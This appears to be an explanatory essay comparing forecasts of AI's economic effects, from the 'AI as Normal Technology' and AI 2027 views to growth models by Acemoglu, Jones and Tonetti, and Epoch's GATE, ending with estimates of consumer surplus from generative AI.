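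Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known figures on adoption come from August 2024, when about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They give more examples in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

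The evidence on thinking models is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A change to the product was enough, and users didn't need years to adapt. oliviahelens also objects that the survey behind the 40 percent figure leaves out companies that build AI into their own systems, and perhaps the heaviest individual users. She thinks the personal computer is a worse comparison than search engines, social media and smartphones, which all spread within years.

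The most contested premise is that better AI won't remove most of the limits. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks, because the obstacles to replacing it are institutional. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many obstacles to AI are also institutional, and that the tasks AI takes over are often not the ones holding up the work (the weak-links problem). They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, and they don't count disappointing model releases as evidence for their view or breakthroughs as evidence against it.

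### How normal their future is

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", but the future they describe doesn't sound very normal. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will play a part in most knowledge work and that most human tasks will involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He calls this a near-total redefinition of work. A favourable reviewer in the law journal Jotwell asks where the two "get off calling generative AI 'normal?'" and expects people to misread the label.

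Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" describes how AI changes society, through decisions by people and institutions over a long period. They never meant that its effects would be mundane or predictable, since powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody foresees. AI companions surprised most observers, for example, while widely predicted harms such as election manipulation had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

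This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves the word "normal" with little meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. The substantial claims are that the change will take decades and that people will stay in control, and neither implies that the change will be small. Narayanan sums up his forecast for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same", and compares AI with the internet, which is now part of most knowledge work but has had only small effects on productivity.

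oliviahelens accepts most of the argument about diffusion and rejects what they conclude from it. Slow adoption, she writes, is a fact about institutions and doesn't show what kind of thing they are adopting. In her view, AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still differ from every earlier technology, because it replaces thinking where the others only assisted it. This seems right as a matter of logic. A slow start is evidence about the next decade and much weaker evidence about the next fifty years.

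### AI 2027 and the automation of research

A rival view is that AI's effects will be modest at first and then abruptly become large. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario for the next few years and predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution did.

In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts that AI will become a superhuman coder in early 2027. By the middle of that year, he expects it to be able to direct teams of AI coders and make its own discoveries. In late 2027 or early 2028, it would know more than any person about building advanced AI and could automate its own development. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.

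The sudden change comes when AI takes over the last human step. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of that work almost instantly. People still need 10 days to do the rest, so research goes at most ten times faster. Once AI can do that work too, the pace no longer depends on human labour, though experiments still need time and computing power. Each improved system can then help build the next. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which this feedback begins with partial automation. Under a wide range of the model's assumptions, AI may go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years.

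The dates in the story are not a consensus forecast, even among the people who wrote it. Eli Lifland, another author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that working through a specific scenario can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this future seemed to them the most likely of the many possible ones, but that the real future would probably differ in many ways. These statements are compatible. If each of four steps has a 70 percent chance of happening on schedule once the previous one has, the whole sequence has only a 24 percent chance, but it may still be more likely than any other story told in as much detail.

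Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the feedback loop. They think researchers are nowhere near automating AI research, and that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because an AI system can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

### Whether AI could speed its own adoption

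The historical argument depends on people having to do the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do comparable work itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, training the staff and answering the regulator's questions. Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers against assuming that AI will repeat the historical delays, partly for this reason and partly because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost instantly.

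Companies might need to reorganise very little to use an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does. They could give it an email account and a manager, as they would a new hire. Its use could also spread without every existing company agreeing to adopt it, since new companies could start with AI staff and compete with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment, or making a product available, is only one step in diffusion. Developers can now give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Adoption then feels sudden and overwhelming because everyone immediately has to decide whether to use it, but most people decide not to, most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing the delay before deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but they were mostly curious early adopters,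 and it apparently took about another year to reach 200 million.

This reply is convincing for the AI systems of 2025, which couldn't manage their own introduction into a company, but less convincing for systems that could. Laws, liability and scarce equipment would still slow those systems down, though learning and integration would probably be faster than they are now.

The reply also has less force against the argument of *AI 2027*, because automating AI research requires adoption only inside an AI company. Its engineers know the product and can change their own procedures without the approvals a hospital would require. oliviahelens reports that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. This suggests that the slow spread of AI among doctors is a poor guide to its spread among AI developers, though it doesn't show that AI can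 direct research. Effects on the wider economy would still depend on adoption outside AI companies.

### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

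The essay relies on the concept of "strong AGI", or "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems.

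They also agree that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. By definition, it would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious new work to move into. So the two groups make similar forecasts for a world where strong AGI comes early, and disagree mostly about how likely that world is.

They agree that in early 2029 the world will "probably still look basically like it does today", with people employed to do most things and no strong AGI. They think AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Small error rates can produce this combination, since a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

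The groups expected that AI in early 2029 wouldn't be able to discover new science independently, but this part of the forecast may already be wrong. In 2026, oliviahelens cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on how much help the model had and on whether mathematics is a science, but it is closer than the essay's forecast implies.

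The agreement about 2029 is also much less firm on one side. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, the three *AI 2027* authors who took part, say they agree "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. If the chance is the same every year, a median five years away implies about a one-third chance within three years, and a median ten years away implies about one-fifth. Kokotajlo could therefore sign a statement that 2029 would probably be ordinary and still think there was a large risk it wouldn't be.

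Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They believe that no laboratory can build strong AGI just by scaling up its models, because general ability depends on a system's environment as well as its design. Such ability would have to develop through use in the real world, which limits how fast it can grow. A reader commenting on their essay doubts that this limit is real, since the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of human activity. But collecting data isn't the same as running trials, and more sensors wouldn't let researchers find out within a month whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over ten years.

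The other group expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Its members add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching the best people at many jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs.

Both groups also expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, so both hold a version of the combined view. When members of the *AI 2027* group ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that would be like predicting electricity at the start of the industrial revolution. This caution is reasonable, but it means they offer no detailed long-run forecast to compare with their opponents'.

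### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Published forecasts vary by decades, partly because they refer to different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date | When they forecast it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Strong AGI, as the joint essay defines it | 2030 | November 2025 |
| Larsen | The same | 2033 | November 2025 |
| Lifland | The same | 2035 | November 2025 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | AGI by the site's criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
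| AI researchers in a large survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2023 |

The Metaculus and survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues, who define high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. A forecaster could reasonably expect the two to arrive many years apart.

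The Metaculus and survey forecasts have moved earlier. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and the survey median went from 2060 to 2047 in a year. The three *AI 2027* forecasters moved their medians later during 2025. When the scenario was published in April, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other two had 2031. The three attribute the change to events since then and to improvements in their model.

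Metaculus has a good record on questions that resolve soon, but this may not carry over to AGI. Its questions need criteria that someone can check, and targets narrow enough to check are usually easier to reach than general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes such forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The survey's weakness is its age, since the researchers answered it in 2023.

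The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about AI's capabilities and its effects. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2025 results, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That suggests something like electricity, well short of explosive growth. The experts disagreed widely about capabilities. A quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

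None of the dates in the table is a forecast of economic change. Someone who accepts 2033 for AGI and adds two decades for adoption would expect the transformation in the 2050s, while someone who thinks AGI will manage its own adoption might expect it before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both calculations because they think strong AGI would itself be a product of years of real-world use, so much of the adoption would have to come before it.

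## How capable AI could add little to growth, or a great deal

Slow adoption could keep growth ordinary for years after AGI arrives, but it can't explain ordinary growth once adoption is complete. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do literally everything people can do. When he did, he concluded that computers might reach that point and that, if they did, "things would go bananas".

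Anyone who predicts both imminent AGI and modest growth has to explain what would stop output from rising much faster than it does now if machines can do every job and companies can build more machines. Economists who forecast modest growth usually assume either that AI will do only a small share of work during the forecast period, or that it will do most work but the remaining tasks will limit output.

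### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) assumes that AI will do a small share of work and estimates that it will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if a firm spends $1,000 on all its tasks and AI makes $46 worth of them 14.4 percent cheaper, the firm saves $6.62, or 0.66 percent.

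| Step | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of American labour tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of what AI could do in each occupation, weighted by wages |
| Share of exposed tasks that AI can do profitably | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments published in 2023 |
| Saving in total costs on those tasks | 14.4% | The labour saving, adjusted for labour's share of each industry's costs |
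| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 |

Many accounts give the result as 0.71 percent, which comes from a draft whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the draft's inputs, and the 20, 23 and 27 percent match those in the published article. The difference therefore probably comes from the step from labour savings to total savings. A gain of 0.71 percent implies a total saving of about 15.4 percent on the affected tasks, instead of 14.4 percent.

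The revision makes little difference, because both versions end with a lower figure of 0.53 percent. The experiments tested easy-to-learn tasks whose results anyone can judge. Acemoglu expects smaller gains on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. He assumes that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and that the hard ones yield a quarter as much gain, which gives 0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or about 0.53 percent.

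GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms invest more when productivity rises. Acemoglu puts the ten-year gain in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent, or up to about 1.56 percent if investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation.

All these figures depend on what Acemoglu holds fixed. He uses two experiments with early chatbots to represent AI's performance for a decade, and a study of computer vision to determine how much work AI of every kind can profitably do. He also leaves out AI's effects on science, because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh reports Acemoglu's view that the estimate would rise considerably only if AI affected more tasks or made new discoveries.

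Acemoglu defends the ten-year limit in an article for Project Syndicate. He thinks nobody can reliably forecast AI's effects two or three decades ahead, but that most effects in the next ten years must come from today's technologies and better versions of them. That defence is reasonable if AI improves slowly, but it doesn't cover AGI arriving in 2030. The same formula would give a gain of 2.9 percent if AI could profitably do every exposed task, and 14.4 percent if it could do every labour task, even with the modest cost savings from 2023. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for the large ones that worry Cunningham.

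Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula but read the evidence on each input differently. Their median estimate is 0.68 points of extra TFP growth *a year*, about ten times Acemoglu's. Several estimates closer to Acemoglu's aren't independent of his. Cunningham's comparison shows that an IMF study of Europe and a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both reuse the 23 percent figure from computer vision, so if that figure is too low, all of these estimates are too low.

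There may already be some evidence that AI's effect on productivity is larger than Acemoglu estimated. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas takes a large upward revision of the aggregate data as a sign of productivity gains from AI. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics. If AI's contribution is already visible, it is probably larger than that. But Imas does not consider the data a final answer, and productivity can rise for many other reasons.

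### How weak links limit the gains

Very capable AI could also produce only modest growth if a few tasks remain difficult. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Conversable Economist explains it, the part that is hardest to replace limits the speed of any complicated process. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

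The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms shift between tasks when relative prices change. If the elasticity is one half and a task's relative price falls 10 percent, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to other tasks, so its share of their spending falls. With an elasticity above one, its share would rise.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for what happens when some tasks become free. If those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, and the elasticity is σ (below one), output rises by the factor:

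(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). This case works like a journey with several legs, one of which is a flight. Making the flight instantaneous hardly helps if it takes 2 percent of the travel time, but lets the traveller make ten times as many trips if it takes 90 percent. The table shows the factor for three elasticities.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
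| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. If the elasticity were one or more, making a single task free would raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti think a value below one is more natural for this reason.

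The same formula can produce small gains at first and very large ones later. Suppose that each year AI takes over tasks worth 2 percent of the original costs, so that after fifty years it does all of them. At an elasticity of one half, output grows by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the 25th, 20 percent in the 45th and 100 percent in the 49th. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, because each step removes a larger share of the tasks that remain.

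The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it ignores what happens to the workers and machines that AI frees. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, those tasks would have up to 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, which would multiply total output by up to that factor again. At an elasticity of one half, the full increase would square the numbers in the table, turning 1.43 into 2.04 and 10 into 100.

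This matters a lot for the formula's best-known application, in which Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive labour for free and that this labour accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 19 percent (they give 18). Jones's own essay also gives 19 percent, but that figure applies to half of all inputs and matches an elasticity of 0.2. In Jones and Tonetti's case, the gain would be closer to 79 percent if the displaced office workers were equally productive elsewhere. Many wouldn't be, since a tax lawyer can't immediately become an electrician, but over twenty years a lot of people could retrain or choose a different career. For their case, 19 percent therefore seems too low as a long-run estimate.

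The formula also gives a rough test of Cunningham's objection. Suppose AGI does "most" economically valuable work for free, and take "most" to mean 60 percent of costs. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5 if none of the freed inputs move to the remaining work, and by up to 3.7 if they all do. Spread over twenty years, that adds between 2 and 7 points to annual growth. Even the low end would roughly double American growth. Real AI needs chips and electricity, so the gains would be smaller. But anyone who expects both this kind of AGI and modest growth must also expect slow adoption, a very low elasticity or high running costs.

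### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate from history how fast the weak links are disappearing. In their model, production is divided into tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms switch a task to machines when machines become the cheaper option.

Jones and Tonetti's main historical finding is that, in American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. In the computer industry since 1987, the gap has been at least 9.5 percentage points a year. They suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays.

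Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost about 87 percent of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks still done by people would have limited the gains from better machines.

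They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. In their model, it can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, which most studies find to be between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point to the share of income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently while computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall, although the share had risen during the late 1990s. These observations come from an economy in which people still do many essential tasks, so they are weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do 99 percent of them.

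The least reliable ingredient is the measure of how much work machines already do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether each one was automated. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti warn that this method is the key "weak link" in their results. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

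### Two futures in the same model

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward. In it, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. They consider one future in which AI continues the historical pattern of private business and another in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March 29, 2026 version.

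| | AI continues the past | AI breaks with the past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible. The result means that growth accelerates until the equations stop describing a real economy, and physical limits would matter long before then. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk contain newer runs with slightly faster growth. The highest rates he labels on the charts are 3 percent if AI continues past trends and 13 percent if it doesn't, but growth rises far above those rates if machines can eventually do every task.

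In the faster future, growth is already 4.2 percent when the simulation begins, about twice the actual American rate. Jones and Tonetti describe their two futures as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them.

In each future, the long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the future where AI continues past trends, these paths look the same for about 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't use growth statistics from the 2030s or even the 2060s to tell which path the economy was on.

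Between these cases is a baseline in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth explodes there depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When output rises by 1 percent, it pays for research that eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of the feedback is larger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. They approximate it from the data as:

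Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x) / 3

x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the growth rate of total output. The 1.43 comes from the elasticity, as 1/(1 − 0.3). In private business, x is 1.7, which makes Φ close to 1, and in the computer industry, x is about 4, which makes Φ about 2.

The exact value of Φ for private business is 0.95. In this supposedly conservative scenario, with population growth of 1 percent, the economy should eventually grow by 19 percent a year, although growth will have reached only 2.5 percent by 2075. The long-run result is extremely sensitive to ChatGPT's judgements. Growth explodes if x is above 1.75. If x is half the reported value, the approximation puts Φ at about 0.57 and long-run growth at only 1.3 percent. The model is much better evidence that acceleration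 could be slow than it is for any particular long-run growth rate.

### Criticisms of the weak-links model

Coey makes five criticisms of the January version.

- New ideas in the model improve every task, but companies have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding them back.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI.
- Its parameters come from past decades, and AI may change how research itself works.
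- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.
- People and machines replace each other completely within a task, whereas in practice they often do a task together, and better machines might speed up the people doing the bottleneck tasks.

The criticism about parameters could change the conclusion by itself. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become harder to find, so doubling the stock of ideas takes eight times as much research spending. If AI helped scientists search and combine earlier work well enough that doubling the stock took only four times as much, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 with everything else unchanged. Growth in the slow scenario would then become explosive, though not necessarily quickly.

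There is also a strong argument from incentives. As other tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of spending, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. But hospitals and schools have faced rising labour costs for decades, and this hasn't produced robot nurses or teachers. Adding digital workers would help only if they could do the bottleneck tasks, and software agents can't do physical work such as rewiring a house.

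The March version came out 18 days after Coey's post. Its computer-industry scenario partly addresses the complaint about relying on the past, but this version still has one stock of ideas for all tasks and no separate digital workers.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the structure of the model but expects machines to take over the last human tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because robots will by then do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person. On the blog's reading, the slow scenario implies that robots won't reach that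 level until the 2040s or later.

This probably accounts for most of the disagreement, as the blog claims. However, there is little evidence that robots will arrive that early. Bayesian Investor relies partly on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. But METR's tasks are done on computers, while a robot also has to cope with wet floors, worn cables and frightened patients, and someone has to manufacture it in large numbers.

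The blog goes too far in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If energy is scarce, a low elasticity limits output just as it does when electricians are scarce. But robots might be able to build more power stations, while nobody can quickly produce more experienced electricians. So the important question is whether machines can produce more of whatever is scarce.

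### The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti cite Trammell and Korinek (2020), Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) among works that find explosive growth possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The argument combines the claims that AI can replace labour, that people will reinvest the proceeds, and that AI can do research.

In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. A bakery with two bakers gets little from its tenth oven. If machines can also do the baking, the owner can double everything and bake twice as much bread. Output is then proportional to capital, and the economy grows at this rate:

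share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that 20 percent of output is reinvested, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, so replacing labour isn't enough to cause explosive growth.

Explosive growth needs more reinvestment, more productive machines or both. If people reinvest half of output, growth rises to 15 percent a year. If machines also become twice as productive per dollar, it rises to 35 percent. Cheap robots would have the same effect as productive ones. A robot that costs one year's wage and does a worker's job produces about a dollar of output a year for each dollar spent on it, ignoring the other equipment it needs. An economy made up of such robots would grow by 15 percent a year at today's rate of reinvestment.

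The claim about AI replacing all labour is weakest on the word "all", because people may prefer human teachers, musicians and athletes even when machines are better. Bayesian Investor replies, correctly, that an industrial empire can expand without these jobs, since robots could build solar panels without human musicians. But GDP weights goods by their prices. If factory goods become almost free and people spend most of their money on human services, measured growth could be slow even while physical production grows very fast. Conversable Economist points out that land and natural resources also remain scarce, because AI won't create more of them.

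People might choose not to reinvest much of their income. A society that expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has less reason to save today. But a 15 percent return would attract a lot of money, and a small group of investors who reinvested nearly everything would soon own most of the economy.

Automated research would make the machines more productive. The number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, but the number of AI researchers can grow with the economy that pays for them. The objection is that research has weak links too. Jones writes that computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti also cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones suggesting that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development. Whether choosing a hypothesis remains a human task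 depends on AI's abilities and can't be determined from growth models.

Korinek and Suh (2024) show how much growth depends on complete automation. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines take over all tasks within 20 years, and growth rises to about 18 percent a year, according to Cunningham's summary. Everyone who wants a job still has one, but wages fall by about 85 percent because machines can do the same work. Their "business as usual" scenario assumes that there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so machines never finish automating them. Growth in the baseline scenario is slower at first, and Acemoglu reports it as 100 percent in total over the next ten years, or about 7 percent a year on average.

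### GATE and its lead author's doubts

The most detailed forecast of explosive growth comes from GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025. In GATE, investment in computing power produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and this automation raises output and speeds up innovation. With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30 percent a year by 2035.

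Growth in GATE rises sharply long before AI can do everything. Cunningham quotes passages with growth above 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and growth of 12 percent at 40 percent automation. These figures probably come from runs with different settings, since growth would otherwise fall as automation advanced. Both are far above what the simple weak-links formula gives. At an elasticity of one half, making 30 percent of costs free raises output once by 43 percent, or about 3.6 percent a year if it takes ten years.

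GATE can exceed this partly because investment in the model is so high. The model assumes a single planner who chooses investment for the whole world to maximise a typical household's lifetime welfare. That planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is most of a year's American GDP. Real companies and governments invested far less. They can't be sure the technology will work, and no company captures all the benefits of its spending. So the default forecast describes what would be worth doing if the model were right and everyone knew it, which is quite different from what people will probably do.

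Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect average American growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. He says that the model produces such growth with some reasonable parameters, but that his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. The research team also presents GATE as a source of qualitative insights, not precise predictions. Erdil holds a version of the combined view, since he takes explosive growth seriously but expects it later than the model projects.

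### What separates the estimates

Cunningham's objection holds against someone who believes machines will soon do every task cheaply but expects growth to stay near 2 percent for decades, a combination that none of these models supports. The objection is much weaker against someone who expects AGI to do most cognitive work but not yet to care for a patient or wire a house. That person can expect moderate growth, but has to defend a claim about how long people will be needed for the remaining tasks.

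Some forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and GATE's. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) assume AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and these workers account for 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain over ten years. In their more optimistic projection, faster innovation adds another percentage point of growth every year. The table compares this with the other estimates. Some figures are additions to growth and others are total growth rates, so small differences between them mean little.

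| Estimate | Effect on growth | Assumption that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year for ten years | AI profitably does 4.6% of tasks and makes no major discoveries |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year for ten years | Same formula, with higher values for the inputs |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | About 2.8 extra points a year | AI helps most cognitive workers and speeds up innovation |
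| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the past | Total growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Weak links disappear at the historical pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI breaks with the past | Total growth of nearly 10% by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Total growth of about 18% a year | Machines do every task within 20 years |
| GATE, default settings | Total growth of 30% a year by 2035 | The world invests in AI on a vast scale, and computing power is enough to automate most tasks |

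## Large effects that economic statistics do not show

Growth models forecast output, so they leave out effects of AI that don't appear in output statistics. AI could be having large effects even if growth matches a forecast of 2 percent. Its benefits may be free, firms may still be paying for the changes that will produce them, or growth might have slowed without AI.

Ordinary GDP growth can't support the belief that AI is having large hidden effects, because growth would also be ordinary if AI did very little. Suppose a forecaster thinks large hidden effects and small effects are equally likely, and expects 2 percent growth in either case. After a year of 2 percent growth, she should still think they are equally likely. She would need other evidence to favour large hidden effects.

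### Services that cost the user nothing

Suppose a tenant asks a free chatbot to explain her lease and saves the $200 she would have paid a lawyer. If she spends the money on a weekend away, GDP is no higher than before, but she has both the advice and the weekend. Economists call her $200 gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. The economist Collis uses this idea in lecture slides to explain how people could adopt AI so fast when economists predict only modest productivity gains. GDP measures production, which no longer tracks welfare when a product is free.

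Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimate this surplus for American users. They ask survey respondents whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for one month in exchange for a randomly chosen one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who accept each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average value of a month's access.

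The average monthly valuation per user was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the second figure by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion, for July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users. Companies collect only a small part of this value. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion and the American generative AI revenue of four leading companies that year at about $7 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

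In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because 12 percent of people would have refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of that mean, so nearly half of the estimated surplus depends on them. Some may run a business that relies on AI and others may have disliked the question, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish them.

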